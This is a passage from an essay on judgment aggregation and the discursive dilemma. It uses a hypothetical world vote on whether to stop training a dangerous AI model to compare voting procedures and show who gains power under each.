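Under a premise-based procedure, the world votes on P and Q, accepts both, and concludes that training must stop. Everyone's vote has equal weight, but 65% of voters think training should continue. A voter who accepts only P thinks the model is dangerous but its safeguards are good enough, yet her vote for P helps to stop training.

Whoever chooses the premises has considerable influence. List explains that the procedure guarantees consistent answers if the premises are logically independent, and complete answers if they also settle every other question on the agenda. P and Q meet both requirements. But the person drafting the ballot could have merged them into one question, such as "Is the model dangerous in a way that its safeguards don't contain?" Only 35% would say yes, so training would continue.

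Under a conclusion-based procedure, people vote only on C. They reject it, so training continues, and the world takes no position on P or Q. List calls an agent "conversable" if she can justify her actions with appropriate reasons. By this standard, the world would not be conversable about its decision. Suppose a second company, whose model is just as powerful but has weaker safeguards, asks whether it may go ahead. The first vote doesn't settle this, because people didn't vote on whether the first model was harmless or whether its safeguards were adequate. Either everyone votes again, or somebody interprets the old result and gains power by doing so.

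Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deliberative democracy fits either of these procedures. People could debate the premises and then each vote on the conclusion, or they could vote on the premises and let the result settle the conclusion. Both procedures involve the same debate among the same people, and neither gives any voter a special position, but only one stops the training. Anyone who could choose the procedure after seeing an opinion poll would in effect be choosing the outcome.

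### The order of the questions

A premise-based procedure is a special case of what List calls a *sequential priority rule*. Under such a rule, the group takes the questions in a fixed order and follows the majority on each one, unless its earlier answers already determine the answer.

The three questions can be decided in six orders. Any two of the majority answers are compatible but together rule out the third, so the majority on the last question always loses.

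| Last question | What the world decides | Majority it overrules |
|---|---|---|
| C | The model is dangerous, its safeguards are inadequate, and training stops | The 65% who reject C |
| Q | The model is dangerous, its safeguards are adequate, and training continues | The 55% who accept Q |
| P | The model is not dangerous, its safeguards are inadequate, and training continues | The 65% who accept P |

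An official who sets the order therefore has far more influence than one vote in several billion would give her. She is still much weaker than a dictator, since she cannot, for instance, get the world to answer no to all three questions. If the majorities had been consistent, the order would have made no difference.

List notes that this dependence on order can be an advantage or a drawback. It suits cases where some propositions are more fundamental than others, as constitutional principles are to ordinary laws. But it also lets an agenda setter manipulate the result. A treaty could reduce that danger by requiring findings about safety to come before any decision to stop training. The order would then have a justification, and nobody could change it to suit a particular case. Drawing lots for the order would give each majority a one-in-three chance of losing, but it would be odd to let chance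 decide whether a model is dangerous.

### Staying as close as possible to the votes

*Distance-based procedures* choose the consistent set of answers that disagrees least with the voters' own. The usual measure is the *Hamming distance*, which counts the propositions on which two sets of answers differ. For every 100 voters, the disagreements are as follows.

| Outcome | On P | On Q | On C | Total |
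|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept P, Q and C (stop) | 35 | 45 | 65 | 145 |
| Accept only P (continue) | 35 | 55 | 35 | 125 |
| Accept only Q (continue) | 65 | 45 | 35 | 145 |
| Accept none (continue) | 65 | 55 | 35 | 155 |

The world would decide that the model is dangerous but its safeguards are adequate, and training would continue. This overrules only the 55% majority on Q, the narrowest of the three majorities. Everyone's answers to every question count equally, so the procedure is strong evidence against the view that consistency requires rule by a few.

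Whoever writes the list of questions can still manipulate the procedure. Suppose a drafter who wants to stop the training adds one rewording of P and three of Q, and everyone treats them as equivalent to the originals. The procedure now counts each disagreement about P twice and each one about Q four times. Stopping scores 315 disagreements and accepting only P scores 325, so training stops even though nobody has changed their mind. Voters would notice a trick this crude, but they might miss a subtler one on a long agenda where the extra questions overlapped only partly with the old ones.

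Long agendas also make results hard to check. Slavkovik and Jamroga (2018), in *Iterative Judgment Aggregation*, observe that rules for combining judgments often produce several equally good results, and that researchers have barely studied how to break the ties. Checking whether a given set of judgments is among the winners is also often intractable, meaning the work grows too quickly with the size of the problem. Anybody can add up the table above by hand, but with a hundred connected propositions, most people would have to trust whoever ran the calculation, and if an AI system ran it, they would depend on that system to report their own decisions about AI.

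Slavkovik and Jamroga propose a procedure that needs no central authority. Each participant announces a consistent set of judgments and sees everyone else's. Participants then move to a neighbouring set if this brings them closer to the others overall, repeating this until everyone agrees or nobody wants to move. The procedure is partly meant as a simple model of how societies form opinions, since people want to share a view with much of their community without giving up too much of their own.

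The result depends on what counts as a neighbouring set of answers. If people may change only one answer at a time, they never reach consensus. The 35% who accept everything cannot change their position, because changing any one answer would make them contradict themselves, and for the same reason nobody else can join them in a single step. If people may instead switch to any consistent set, and all switches count as equally large, everyone joins the largest bloc, the 35% who want to stop. A 65% majority for continuing then becomes unanimous support for stopping, without any official making a ruling.

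Real voters would probably be more stubborn than this. But the example shows that whoever designs the procedure would still have influence without a central authority. With billions of participants, somebody would also have to collect their opinions and report them accurately after every round.

### Thresholds and vetoes

A supermajority threshold above two-thirds would rule out a contradiction here. But the largest majorities in the example are 65%, so the world would decide nothing.

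A lower threshold of 60% would happen to avoid a contradiction in this case. The world would accept P, reject C and leave Q open, without drawing the obvious conclusion that the safeguards are adequate. But the same threshold would produce a contradiction if the world were split equally among voters who accept everything, voters who accept only P and voters who accept only Q.

If a judgment needs more than two-thirds of the vote, any third of the voters can block it. They cannot impose a judgment of their own, so the rule does not let a minority govern in the usual sense, but it does give power to whoever chose the default that applies when no judgment passes. Training continues if companies may train models until somebody tells them to stop, and it stops if they need permission first. In either case, 65% of the world's voters could want a change and not get it.

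Under a *veto with a default*, the group rejects any proposition that even one voter rejects. This overrules the majorities on both P and Q. The group concludes that the model is harmless and its safeguards are adequate, and training continues. Only the 15% of voters who reject every proposition agree with all of this.

A single objector would have had the same effect as those 15%, so they have not really taken control. Among billions of people, somebody will nearly always object, so the votes hardly matter. The people who worded the law in practice decided the case when they required everyone's agreement to stop rather than to continue.

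The rule concentrates power if only a few voters have a veto. If five states had to agree before the world accepted any judgment, they would be an oligarchy in List's sense, though they would mainly have the power to prevent decisions. If one of the five accepted all three propositions, another accepted only P and another only Q, the five would not agree on any proposition, and the default would again apply.

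### Second votes, specialists and leaders

All of these procedures turn votes into a result mechanically. Pettit also describes a procedure in which the members themselves decide how to remove a contradiction. The group takes a *straw vote*, or provisional vote, on each question as it comes up and checks the result against its earlier judgments. If they conflict, the members discuss which judgment to give up and vote on that. Unlike a premise-based procedure, this lets them keep their earlier judgments in one case and revise them in another.

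In the stop-training case, somebody would report that the three majority answers conflict, and the world would choose between stopping (accepting C), dropping P and dropping Q. A choice among three options raises the usual problems of voting. If the 15% who reject everything abstained and everyone else voted for the option that matched their own view, stopping would win with 35%, against 30% for dropping Q and 20% for dropping P. But stopping would lose a run-off against dropping Q if everyone who opposed stopping cared more about the outcome than the reasons. The result can therefore depend on the design of the final ballot, just as it can depend on the order of the questions under a sequential rule.

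Deciding questions together spreads power widely, and it lets everyone see the problem and object to the options on offer. Its main drawback at the scale of humanity is practical. A committee can easily discuss its contradictions and vote again, but billions of people could do so only occasionally.

List and Pettit's *distributed procedure* reduces the work by dividing it among subgroups. Each subgroup judges a different premise, and the conclusion follows from their answers. One panel could judge whether the model is dangerous, and another whether its safeguards are adequate. Whatever its effect on accuracy, the procedure distributes power less equally than a general vote, because most people have no say on either premise and whoever appoints the panels can often determine the result.

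List applies several procedures to the French Constituent Assembly's votes of 1789, and his example shows that the outcome can depend on which group decides which question. If the reactionaries judge whether stability is desirable and the moderates judge whether two chambers would provide it, the reactionaries answer no, the moderates answer yes, and the Assembly rejects a second chamber. If the two groups swap questions, both answer yes, and the Assembly introduces one.

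Panels of specialists can produce a decision that none of their members wants. Suppose everyone on the danger panel thinks the model is dangerous but its safeguards are adequate, while everyone on the safeguards panel thinks the safeguards are inadequate but the model isn't dangerous. Each panel decides its own question, so the group concludes that the model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate. Training stops, although every panel member thinks it should continue. List mentions impossibility results by Dietrich and himself that show similar difficulties when groups defer to experts.

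Choosing panels by lot would prevent anyone from packing them, but the panels would have to be fairly large. Since 55% of the world thinks the safeguards are inadequate, roughly one in six random panels of 101 people would have a majority who think they are adequate. With 1,001 people, this would happen less than once in a thousand draws.

The world could instead hand over all three questions, but a committee could reach the same contradiction unless its members happened to think alike. If it had one member from each of the three largest blocs, their votes would repeat the contract case exactly, with majorities of two to one for P, for Q and against C. The committee would then need a whole-agenda procedure of its own.

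A single leader with consistent views removes the dilemma, but the result then depends on which bloc she comes from. A leader from the 35% bloc would stop the training, and a leader from any other bloc would let it continue. Voters could choose her for her position on C and dismiss her if she changed it, which would give them some control over the outcome. Power would still clearly be concentrated, because her judgments alone would be the group's judgments while she held office.

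### Degrees of belief

People could also average their probabilities for each proposition. If each voter in the example is certain of their answers, the average probability is 0.65 for P, 0.55 for Q and 0.35 for C. These figures are coherent because they fit a single assignment of probabilities: 0.35 that both premises are true, 0.30 that only P is, 0.20 that only Q is, and 0.15 that neither is.

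List reports a theorem by McConway that, for any sufficiently rich set of propositions, taking a weighted average of people's probabilities is the only method that always gives coherent probabilities, treats each proposition separately and respects unanimous opinions. If the weights are equal, nobody dominates. But the theorem also allows all the weight to go to one person, so anyone who can set the weights could still concentrate power, perhaps by giving most of the weight to a few chosen experts.

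If the group then accepts every claim with a probability above one half, the contradiction comes back, and a higher cut-off has the same effect as a supermajority threshold. The group could also accept the most likely complete set of answers, which is that P, Q and C are all true. It would then stop the training even though it thought there was only a 35% chance that training needed to stop.

The *lottery paradox* is a similar problem in philosophy. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who believes every claim that is at least 99% likely will believe that each ticket will lose, and also that one of them will win. Any higher threshold below 100% leads to the same contradiction in a large enough lottery.

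*The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox* (Douven and Romeijn 2007) uses this connection to prove a variation on List and Pettit's theorem. This version makes different assumptions about the agenda and people's opinions, but it covers more voting rules, including some that violate independence. So looking at all the votes together doesn't always avoid the problem. The lottery suggests why, since its tickets are all alike and a rule that treats the propositions about them alike gives no grounds for picking a winner. A premise-based or sequential procedure avoids this by treating some propositions differently from others, but somebody has to decide which ones.

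A group that only needs to act could do so without firm judgments, by comparing how bad it would be to stop unnecessarily with how bad it would be to fail to stop when necessary. With a 35% chance that stopping is necessary, it should stop if the second mistake is more than about 1.86 times as bad as the first (0.65 ÷ 0.35). But this comparison requires shared values as well as shared probabilities, and combining the two is surprisingly difficult.

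Suppose half of the voters think there is a 90% chance that the model is dangerous. They value stopping a dangerous model at 10 points and stopping a harmless one at −14. The other half think the chance is only 10%, and they would want a dangerous model as a weapon. They value stopping a dangerous model at −14 and stopping a harmless one, which they consider a waste of money, at 10. Both halves expect stopping to be worth 7.6 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 14), so everyone wants to stop.

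If the group averages probabilities and values separately, it puts the chance of danger at 50% and values stopping at −2 points whether or not the model is dangerous. It therefore continues the training, even though every voter wants to stop.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that averaging is not the only method with this problem. They considered groups that derive their beliefs only from members' beliefs and their values only from members' values. If such a group also adopts every belief its members all share, and never picks an option when everyone prefers another, then its beliefs must always be those of one particular member. Mongin reached similarly negative results in 1995 without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately, provided its members differ enough in both.

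These results would support the centralizer if a group had to follow every unanimous preference. But the voters in the example agree only because they hold opposite beliefs and opposite values, and at least half of them must be badly wrong about the model. Mongin's doubts about agreement for incompatible reasons apply here too. A group willing to overrule this kind of agreement could keep averaging with equal weights without making anyone a dictator. Somebody would still have to put everyone's values on a common scale, which would give that person another way to influence the result.

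### Where the power goes

The table below compares the procedures. "Who can steer it" means whoever can change the result without changing anyone's opinion.

| Procedure | Result in the example | Whose judgments count | Who can steer it | Needs a single binding authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Stop | Everyone's, on P and Q | Whoever chooses the premises | No, if the premises are clear |
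| Conclusion-based | Continue, with no shared reasons | Everyone's, on C | Whoever limits the vote to C | No, unless later cases need an interpreter |
| Sequential | Stop if P and Q come first; continue if C does | Everyone's, until earlier answers settle the rest | Whoever chooses the order | No, if the order is fixed |
| Distance-based | Continue, because the safeguards are adequate | Everyone's, on everything | Whoever lists the questions and defines distance | No, if people can check the result |
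| Step-by-step consensus | No consensus, or stop | Everyone's, on everything | Whoever defines the permitted moves | No |
| Threshold above two-thirds | No decision | Everyone's, but any third can block | Whoever sets the default | No |
| Veto with a default | Continue | Any one objector's | Whoever words the law | No |
| Straw vote with feedback | Depends on the final vote | Everyone's, more than once | Whoever drafts the final ballot | No, but somebody must organize the votes |
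| Specialist panels | Depends on the panels | Each panel's, on one premise | Whoever appoints the panels | No, authority is divided between them |
| Committee | Depends on its members and its procedure | The committee's | Whoever appoints it | Yes |
| Leader | Depends on the leader | The leader's | Whoever appoints her | Yes |
| Averaged probabilities | No decision without a cut-off or agreed costs | Everyone's, according to their weight | Whoever sets the weights and the cut-off | No |

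The procedures marked "no" still need people to accept a common rule about which result counts. Whichever procedure is used, a decision to stop also needs a way to make companies comply. Letting the training continue needs no enforcement, so a world without a strong authority is biased towards continuing, and none of these voting rules would correct that bias.

Leaders, committees, specialist panels and vetoes reserved for a few all concentrate power. Choosing panel members by lot makes this less dangerous, because nobody can pick the people who decide. Premise-based, sequential and distance-based procedures are also whole-agenda procedures, but they count everyone's votes, so whole-agenda procedures need not put a few people in charge of every judgment. They do move some power to whoever sets the agenda, so a formally equal vote can still be unfair.

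On a fixed list of questions, all three procedures follow the majorities whenever the majorities are consistent. An agenda setter can exploit the order or the measure of distance only when the majorities conflict. Under a supermajority threshold or a universal veto, whoever sets the default has power much more often, because even consistent majorities may be too small to change it. Supermajorities and vetoes can therefore leave more power with the people who wrote the rules, even though they may look like protection against domination.

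The greatest danger under a whole-agenda procedure is that the agenda setter can also decide which questions are on the list. She might create a conflict by splitting one question into several, or hide one by merging several questions. List describes work by Dietrich that makes this kind of choice explicit by specifying, for each procedure, which propositions are relevant to which others. The group's judgment on a proposition may depend only on votes about the propositions relevant to it. In a premise-based procedure, for example, the premises are relevant to the conclusion, but the conclusion is not relevant to the premises.

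A global body could publish such a map and agree on it before anyone knew which model it would apply to. One group could then propose the questions, and another could check that they fitted the map. Powerful states could still make the first agreement unfair by pressing for a definition of "dangerous" that excluded their own models, but they would have to do so in public and years in advance, without knowing how people would vote.

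## What is lost when a group overrides most of its members

If the world voted on the reasons and stopped the training as a result, it would be doing something that 65% of voters opposed. How much that matters depends on whether the 65% were likely to be right, whether people voted honestly, and whether the losers have good reason to accept the result.

### When most people are probably wrong

The usual argument for trusting majorities on factual questions is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose each voter is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and voters make mistakes independently. The majority is then more reliable than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. List compares voters to tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Ten tosses will sometimes produce more tails than heads, but a thousand almost never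 will.

Connected questions complicate this, because people can be fairly good at judging each premise and still be bad at judging the conclusion. Suppose the model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, and each voter has a 60% chance of being right about each premise, independently of the other. A voter will conclude that training must stop only if she is right about both, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. A large group voting on the premises will almost certainly accept both and stop the training. If it votes directly on the conclusion, it will almost certainly let the training continue, because about 64% of its members will be wrong about at least one premise.

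A voter is less likely to reach the wrong conclusion when a premise is false. If the model is dangerous but its safeguards are adequate, training should continue, and she gets this wrong only if she believes both that the model is dangerous and that its safeguards are inadequate. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. If both premises are false, the chance falls to 16%.

*Democracy and Argument*, by Bovens and Rabinowicz, gives formulas for the chance that a group decides correctly. The results below are for voters who are right 60% of the time.

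| True premises | 3 voters, voting on premises | 3 voters, voting on conclusion | 101 voters, voting on premises | 101 voters, voting on conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 42% | 30% | 96% | 0.2% |
| One | 77% | 85% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| Neither | 88% | 93% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The larger group's vote on the conclusion looks excellent in the last two rows only because it nearly always lets the training continue. List compares this to a medical test that tells every patient they are healthy.

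In the smaller group, voting on the conclusion can work better. If each premise has an even chance of being true, three voters decide correctly about 73% of the time by voting on the conclusion and 71% by voting on the premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that voting on the conclusion does best when voters are few and not very competent and the conclusion is unlikely to be true. Under these conditions, the group is most likely to reach the right conclusion by accident.

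A group that votes on the premises is always at least as likely to reach the right answer for the right reasons as one that votes on the conclusion. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) also reports this. If a majority of voters are right about both premises, a majority must be right about each one, but the reverse doesn't hold. The three voters in the table have a 42% chance of being right for the right reasons if they vote on the premises, and a 30% chance if they vote on the conclusion. This matters when a group will use its findings again. If humanity rightly let training continue, but only because it wrongly thought the model was harmless, it might later decide that the model didn't need its safeguards.

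The advantage of voting on premises depends on how competent the voters are. With two premises, a large group can safely vote directly on the conclusion if each voter is right about each premise more than about 71% of the time. With four premises, the figure is 84%. If voters are right less than half the time, as they might be on technical questions about AI, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. For a larger group to be more reliable, voters' mistakes must also be fairly independent. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that the Condorcet jury theorem still holds when opinion leaders have some influence, but not when their influence is overwhelming. A few widely used AI models might have that much influence.

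Sometimes people are better at judging the conclusion than the premises. In an example from List, the board of a space agency has to decide whether a shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. Suppose one component is faulty. Each expert has a 60% chance of realizing that something is wrong, made up of a 30% chance of blaming the first component, 20% the second and 10% the third. A large board voting on each component would find no fault in any of them and declare the shuttle safe, although about 60% of its members thought it was unsafe. Experts could easily be in this position with an AI model that behaved strangely for reasons nobody understood.

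Breaking a question into smaller parts can therefore make a group less accurate. Bovens and Rabinowicz add that the result can depend on how finely the group divides the question. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and its safeguards count as inadequate if thieves could steal it or users could trick it. Majorities might reject each of these four claims but still agree that the model is dangerous and that its safeguards are inadequate. Training would then continue if the group voted on the four specific claims, but stop if it voted on the two broader ones.

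The kind of mistake a group risks making also matters. When a conclusion requires several premises to be true, a group is more likely to accept it if members vote on each premise than if they vote on the conclusion directly. Voting on premises therefore favours caution when the conclusion is that training must stop, but favours risk when the conclusion is that a company may release a model because it has passed every safety test.

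### Lying about the reasons

All these calculations assume that people vote honestly. Voting on premises gives them a reason not to if they care only about the outcome.

In the vote on stopping the model, 20% of voters think the safeguards are inadequate but the model is harmless, so they want training to continue. In total, 55% of voters think the safeguards are inadequate, so that premise would fail if just over a quarter of those 20% pretended to think the safeguards were adequate. The 30% who think the model is dangerous but its safeguards are adequate could also keep training going if just over half of them pretended to think the model was harmless.

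List explains that people who care only about the outcome do best to accept every premise if they accept the conclusion, and to reject every premise if they don't. If everyone did this, each premise would get 35% of the vote and training would continue, just as if the world had voted on the conclusion. Dietrich and List proved that voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion always lead to the same decision when all voters behave this way.

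The majority would then get what it wanted, but the group would lose any accuracy it had gained by voting on the premises. It would also officially find that the model was harmless and its safeguards were adequate, when most members believed neither. If it tried to keep later decisions consistent with these findings, one dishonest vote could distort its policy for years. A direct vote on the conclusion would have produced the same decision without recording false findings.

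Other procedures can't fully solve the problem. Dietrich and List call a procedure *manipulable* if a voter can sometimes make the group's judgment on a proposition match her own by misreporting what she thinks. They proved that, on agendas like this one with three or more voters, a procedure is manipulable if it works for every combination of opinions, treats voters equally, respects unanimous judgments, and always gives complete and consistent answers. A group can avoid manipulation by voting only on the conclusion, or by requiring a large supermajority and leaving many questions open.

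People who care most about the group getting the premises right have no reason to lie. List suggests that public debate might encourage this attitude and that people might be afraid of being caught lying. He admits nobody knows how far a group could rely on either effect. Both seem more likely in a committee whose members know one another than in a secret ballot of billions. Diplomats would be easier to catch, but their governments might also gain the most from lying.

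Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that voting on the conclusion also makes it easier to be dishonest, because it hides people's reasoning. Voters can ignore the agreed criteria or add private ones. Someone who owned shares in the AI company could vote to continue training without having to claim that the model was safe.

### When a group overrides everyone

Overriding every member of a group is harder to justify than overriding most of them. Pettit's worker-owned company could override every member by voting on the reasons for a decision. In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, Nehring (2005) asks how often groups that decide each premise separately risk violating the *Pareto principle*, which holds that a group should choose an outcome if everyone prefers it.

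The risk of overriding everyone depends on how the premises determine the outcome. If the outcome requires two premises to be true, majority voting on the premises never overrides everyone, because the two majorities always share a member who accepts both. If the outcome requires three, as in the company example, the group can avoid this by accepting a premise only when more than two-thirds of its members do.

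Suppose a treaty requires training to stop if a model fails at least two of four safety tests, and three equally large blocs disagree about which tests it failed.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed | Yes |
| Bloc B | Failed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Yes |
| Bloc C | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Yes |
| Majority | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed | No |

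Every bloc thinks training should stop, but a majority finds a failure on only one test, so training continues. The treaty could instead count a test as failed if any one bloc thought so. But then, if each bloc thought the model had failed only one test, and each named a different one, the group would count three failures and stop the training against every bloc's wishes.

Nehring proved that adjusting the thresholds cannot solve this. When an outcome depends on five or more premises, and no single premise is necessary or sufficient for it, every rule that decides the premises separately will sometimes override everyone unless one person dictates the answers. The same is true when the outcome requires a certain number of premises out of four or more, unless it requires only one or all of them. Some other decision rules avoid the problem, but only by giving people vetoes or letting one person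 decide at least one premise. The theorem assumes that extra support for a premise never causes the group to reject it, and that accepting an extra premise never changes the outcome from yes to no.

A group can also avoid overriding everyone by deciding the premises together. Nehring describes a *maxmin rule*, which scores each consistent set of answers by the support for its least popular judgment and chooses the set with the highest score. This rule never violates a unanimous judgment, but it can make the group's reasons look like excuses. In his example of a seven-judge panel, two judges change their minds about whether the defendant had a duty to take care, and the panel then reverses its finding on whether he was negligent, even though no judge has changed their mind about negligence.

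### Deciding for oneself and deciding for others

Nehring argues that overriding everyone is sometimes right. He imagines two people considering an investment that will return ten times its cost if two unrelated events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One thinks the first event is 90% likely and the second 10% likely, and the other thinks the reverse. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9%, slightly too low to justify investing. But if they average their estimates for each event, they get 50% for both, which makes the chance of success 25%.

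If the two are investing their own money, Nehring calls it a case of *shared self-interest* and thinks they should not invest. They already know each other's estimates, so the average gives them no new information. Investing because of the average would mean telling each of them that they are wrong about their own interests.

If the two investors are trustees managing money for a child, Nehring calls it a case of *shared responsibility*. What they want for themselves no longer matters, and their opinions count only as evidence about what is best for the child. If the evidence about each event is independent, it shouldn't matter that the person who is optimistic about one is pessimistic about the other. So they could be right to invest together even though each would be right to refuse alone. Nehring admits that this is close to a paradox and thinks resolving it requires treating the group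 as an agent distinct from its members, much as Pettit does.

Decisions about AI that bind everyone involve both self-interest and responsibility for others, a combination that Nehring leaves for future work. People would be voting on their own jobs and safety, but also on the lives of children and future generations, who have no vote. It would be hard to justify imposing a measure meant only to protect the world's adults if all of them opposed it, but billions of people will almost never agree unanimously. Councils and expert panels can be unanimous, but their members are more like trustees because they are supposed to decide on behalf of others. Overriding all the members may therefore be acceptable if the people they serve can still hold the council or panel to account. It would be less acceptable if a council's members were mainly bargaining over their own countries' interests.

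Overriding a majority is easier to defend than overriding everyone. Nehring accepts that it may be justified even when people vote in their own interest, and that requiring shared reasons can protect a minority whose position is better supported.

### Agreeing on what to do, or on why

The minimal liberal and comprehensive deliberative accounts disagree about whether a legitimate decision needs shared reasons. According to List, defenders of the minimal liberal account think that people who agree on a policy often don't need to agree on the reasons for it, may be unable to, and may do harm by trying. If a legislature declared that it was protecting a habitat out of respect for God's creation, it might lose atheists who would otherwise have supported the protection. Defenders of the comprehensive deliberative account worry that a majority that gives no public reasons may be acting on a passing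 mood or treating others unfairly.

List thinks the right approach depends on the case. Suppose three judges all think a defendant belongs in prison, but each thinks he committed a different crime, so a majority rejects each charge. List would have the court decide each charge separately, so the defendant would go free even though every judge thinks he is guilty of something. Suppose instead that the judges all want a new trial, but each because of a different procedural error. The votes have the same pattern, but List leans towards granting the new trial, because wrongly refusing one could do the defendant a serious injustice.

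A decision to punish an AI company would be like the first case, since the company could hardly defend itself against a charge that its judges had not agreed on. A short pause to inspect a model would be more like the second. If everyone thought something was seriously wrong with the model, it would be reckless to continue just because they disagreed about what.

### Being overridden is different from being ignored

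People who lose on a conclusion may still have influenced the decision. When the world votes on the premises in the stop-training case, it overrides the 65% who want training to continue, but it still counts their votes on the danger and the safeguards. They could have kept training going by persuading just over 5% of the world's voters that the safeguards were adequate. Under a dictator, they could have changed the result only by persuading the dictator.

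The difference would be less reassuring if the same people lost every time or the public had no realistic way to challenge the official findings. A global body could help by publishing the vote on each premise along with its decision. People who opposed the decision to stop would then know that the vote on the safeguards was the closest and that they should focus their arguments there.

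## How often a world-sized group would contradict itself

A global body has to overrule a majority only when the majorities on connected questions conflict, so the strength of these objections depends on how often that would happen. A large vote cancels out individual quirks but not the overall pattern of opinion, which can itself be contradictory, so such conflicts may not be rare even in a group of billions.

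### Why size does not help

Suppose a conclusion requires two premises, and 60% of people accept each one. If accepting one premise makes a person no more or less likely to accept the other, only 36% accept both. The other 64% reject the conclusion, even though a majority accepts each premise. This holds for a thousand people or eight billion, as long as they divide in the same way.

The same calculation works for any number of premises. If a share s of the group accepts each of k premises, and opinions on them are unrelated, then a share s^k accepts all of them. The group contradicts itself when s is above one half and s^k is below one half. For two premises, this happens when s is between 50% and about 71%. The upper limit rises to about 87% for five premises and about 93% for ten. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, proves a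 version of this result in which all the premises are true and s is each person's chance of judging a premise correctly.

The reverse problem arises when any one of several reasons is enough. Suppose a treaty stops training if a model shows at least one of five warning signs, and for each sign, 20% of people think the model shows it. A large majority then rejects each sign, but if people's opinions on the signs are independent, 67% think the model shows at least one and so want training to stop.

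In practice, opinions on different premises are often related. Someone who worries about AI in general may well think both that a model is dangerous and that its safeguards are inadequate. If 60% of people accept each premise, the share accepting both could be anything from 20% to 60%, and the contradiction disappears once that share passes 50%. Reaching 50% requires a correlation of about 0.58, where 0 means the opinions are unrelated and 1 means they always go together. Narrower majorities require a higher correlation, about 0.80 if 55% accept each premise.

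Opinions can also be negatively correlated. If people took heavy safeguards as a sign that a model is dangerous, those who accepted one premise would tend to reject the other. List cites a possible example from a 1990 referendum in California, where the electorate accepted two environmental proposals and rejected a third. In a sample of voters, fewer than 6% had voted that way on all three. If opinions had been unrelated, the figure would have been at least 12.5%, although voters who skipped a question may explain part of the difference. The result was not a formal contradiction, because nothing else on the ballot depended on the three answers together. But List thinks the winning combination would presumably have failed if people had voted on it as a package.

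### The one-in-four benchmark

Estimates of the chance of a contradiction often start by treating every consistent set of opinions as equally likely. With two premises, a person can accept both, only the first, only the second or neither, so each of these has a 25% chance. In a large group, each premise then has a 50% chance of winning a majority, and the chance that both do is 25% (½ × ½). Only about 25% of the group accepts both premises, so a majority will almost certainly reject the conclusion. The chance of a contradiction is therefore about 25%.

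List's exact calculations match this and show how quickly the result changes when opinions are not evenly spread. Each row below gives the chances that a person accepts both premises, only the first, only the second, or neither.

| Both / first / second / neither | 3 people | 11 people | 101 people | 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 26% / 25% / 25% / 24% | 10% | 24% | 34% | 54% |
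| 30% / 25% / 25% / 20% | 11% | 32% | 71% | Over 99% |
| 24% / 27% / 25% / 24% | 10% | 21% | 24% | 19% |
| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 13% | 30% | 16% | Under 1% |

In the second row, each premise has 51% support, and the chance of a contradiction approaches certainty as the group grows. In the fourth row, the second premise has only 49% support, and the chance approaches zero. If eight billion people decided independently, luck would typically move a result by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, so even a tiny lean toward one side would decide the result. Real people influence one another, but List notes that large numbers can have the same effect despite some dependence between voters.

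An even spread is unrealistic because hardly any population is perfectly balanced on every question. The benchmark also misleadingly suggests that contradictions become rarer as premises are added. It puts the chance of a contradiction at one in eight with three premises, and each further premise halves it. But if every premise has, say, 60% support and opinions are unrelated, a large group will contradict itself however many premises there are.

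The published version of the paper, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (List, 2005), also considers a different assumption, that every possible division of the group among the four opinions is equally likely. For two premises and a large group, the probability of a contradiction is then one in eight. Neither figure is a forecast, because the probability that a group as large as humanity would contradict itself on a particular agenda is close to either zero or one, and only evidence about people's opinions could settle which.

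### When opinions line up

A group can't contradict itself if its members can stand in a single line so that, for every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents are on the other. This condition is called unidimensional alignment. Suppose five people judge the three propositions from the invented world vote: the model is dangerous (P), its safeguards are inadequate (Q) and training must stop (C).

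| | P | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 5 | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (4–1) | No (3–2) | No (3–2) |

The people stand in a line from most to least worried, and the group agrees on everything with Person 3, who is in the middle.

Now suppose Person 4 decides that the model is harmless but its safeguards are inadequate. P and Q then have three supporters each but C has only two, so the group contradicts itself. The five people can no longer be put in an order that fits their opinions.

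On this agenda, alignment fails whenever some people accept both premises, some accept only P and some accept only Q, and billions of people will include some of each. But List points out that alignment is sufficient for consistency, not necessary, and a population close to alignment is fairly safe from contradiction. If only 4% of people accept Q alone, the majorities can conflict only when between 46% and 50% accept both premises. In the world vote, 20% accepted Q alone, which widened that range to between 30% and 50%, and the 35% who accepted both premises fell within it.

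### Riker's argument and the evidence on cycles

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that such problems undermine the idea of a popular will. He was mainly concerned with Condorcet's cycles, which make the winner depend on the order of the votes. The result may then reflect the agenda setter's wishes more than the voters', and nobody can tell from the result whether a different order would have produced a different winner. List and colleagues report that he expected a shared view of the political dimension to prevent cycles only on "issues of minor importance".

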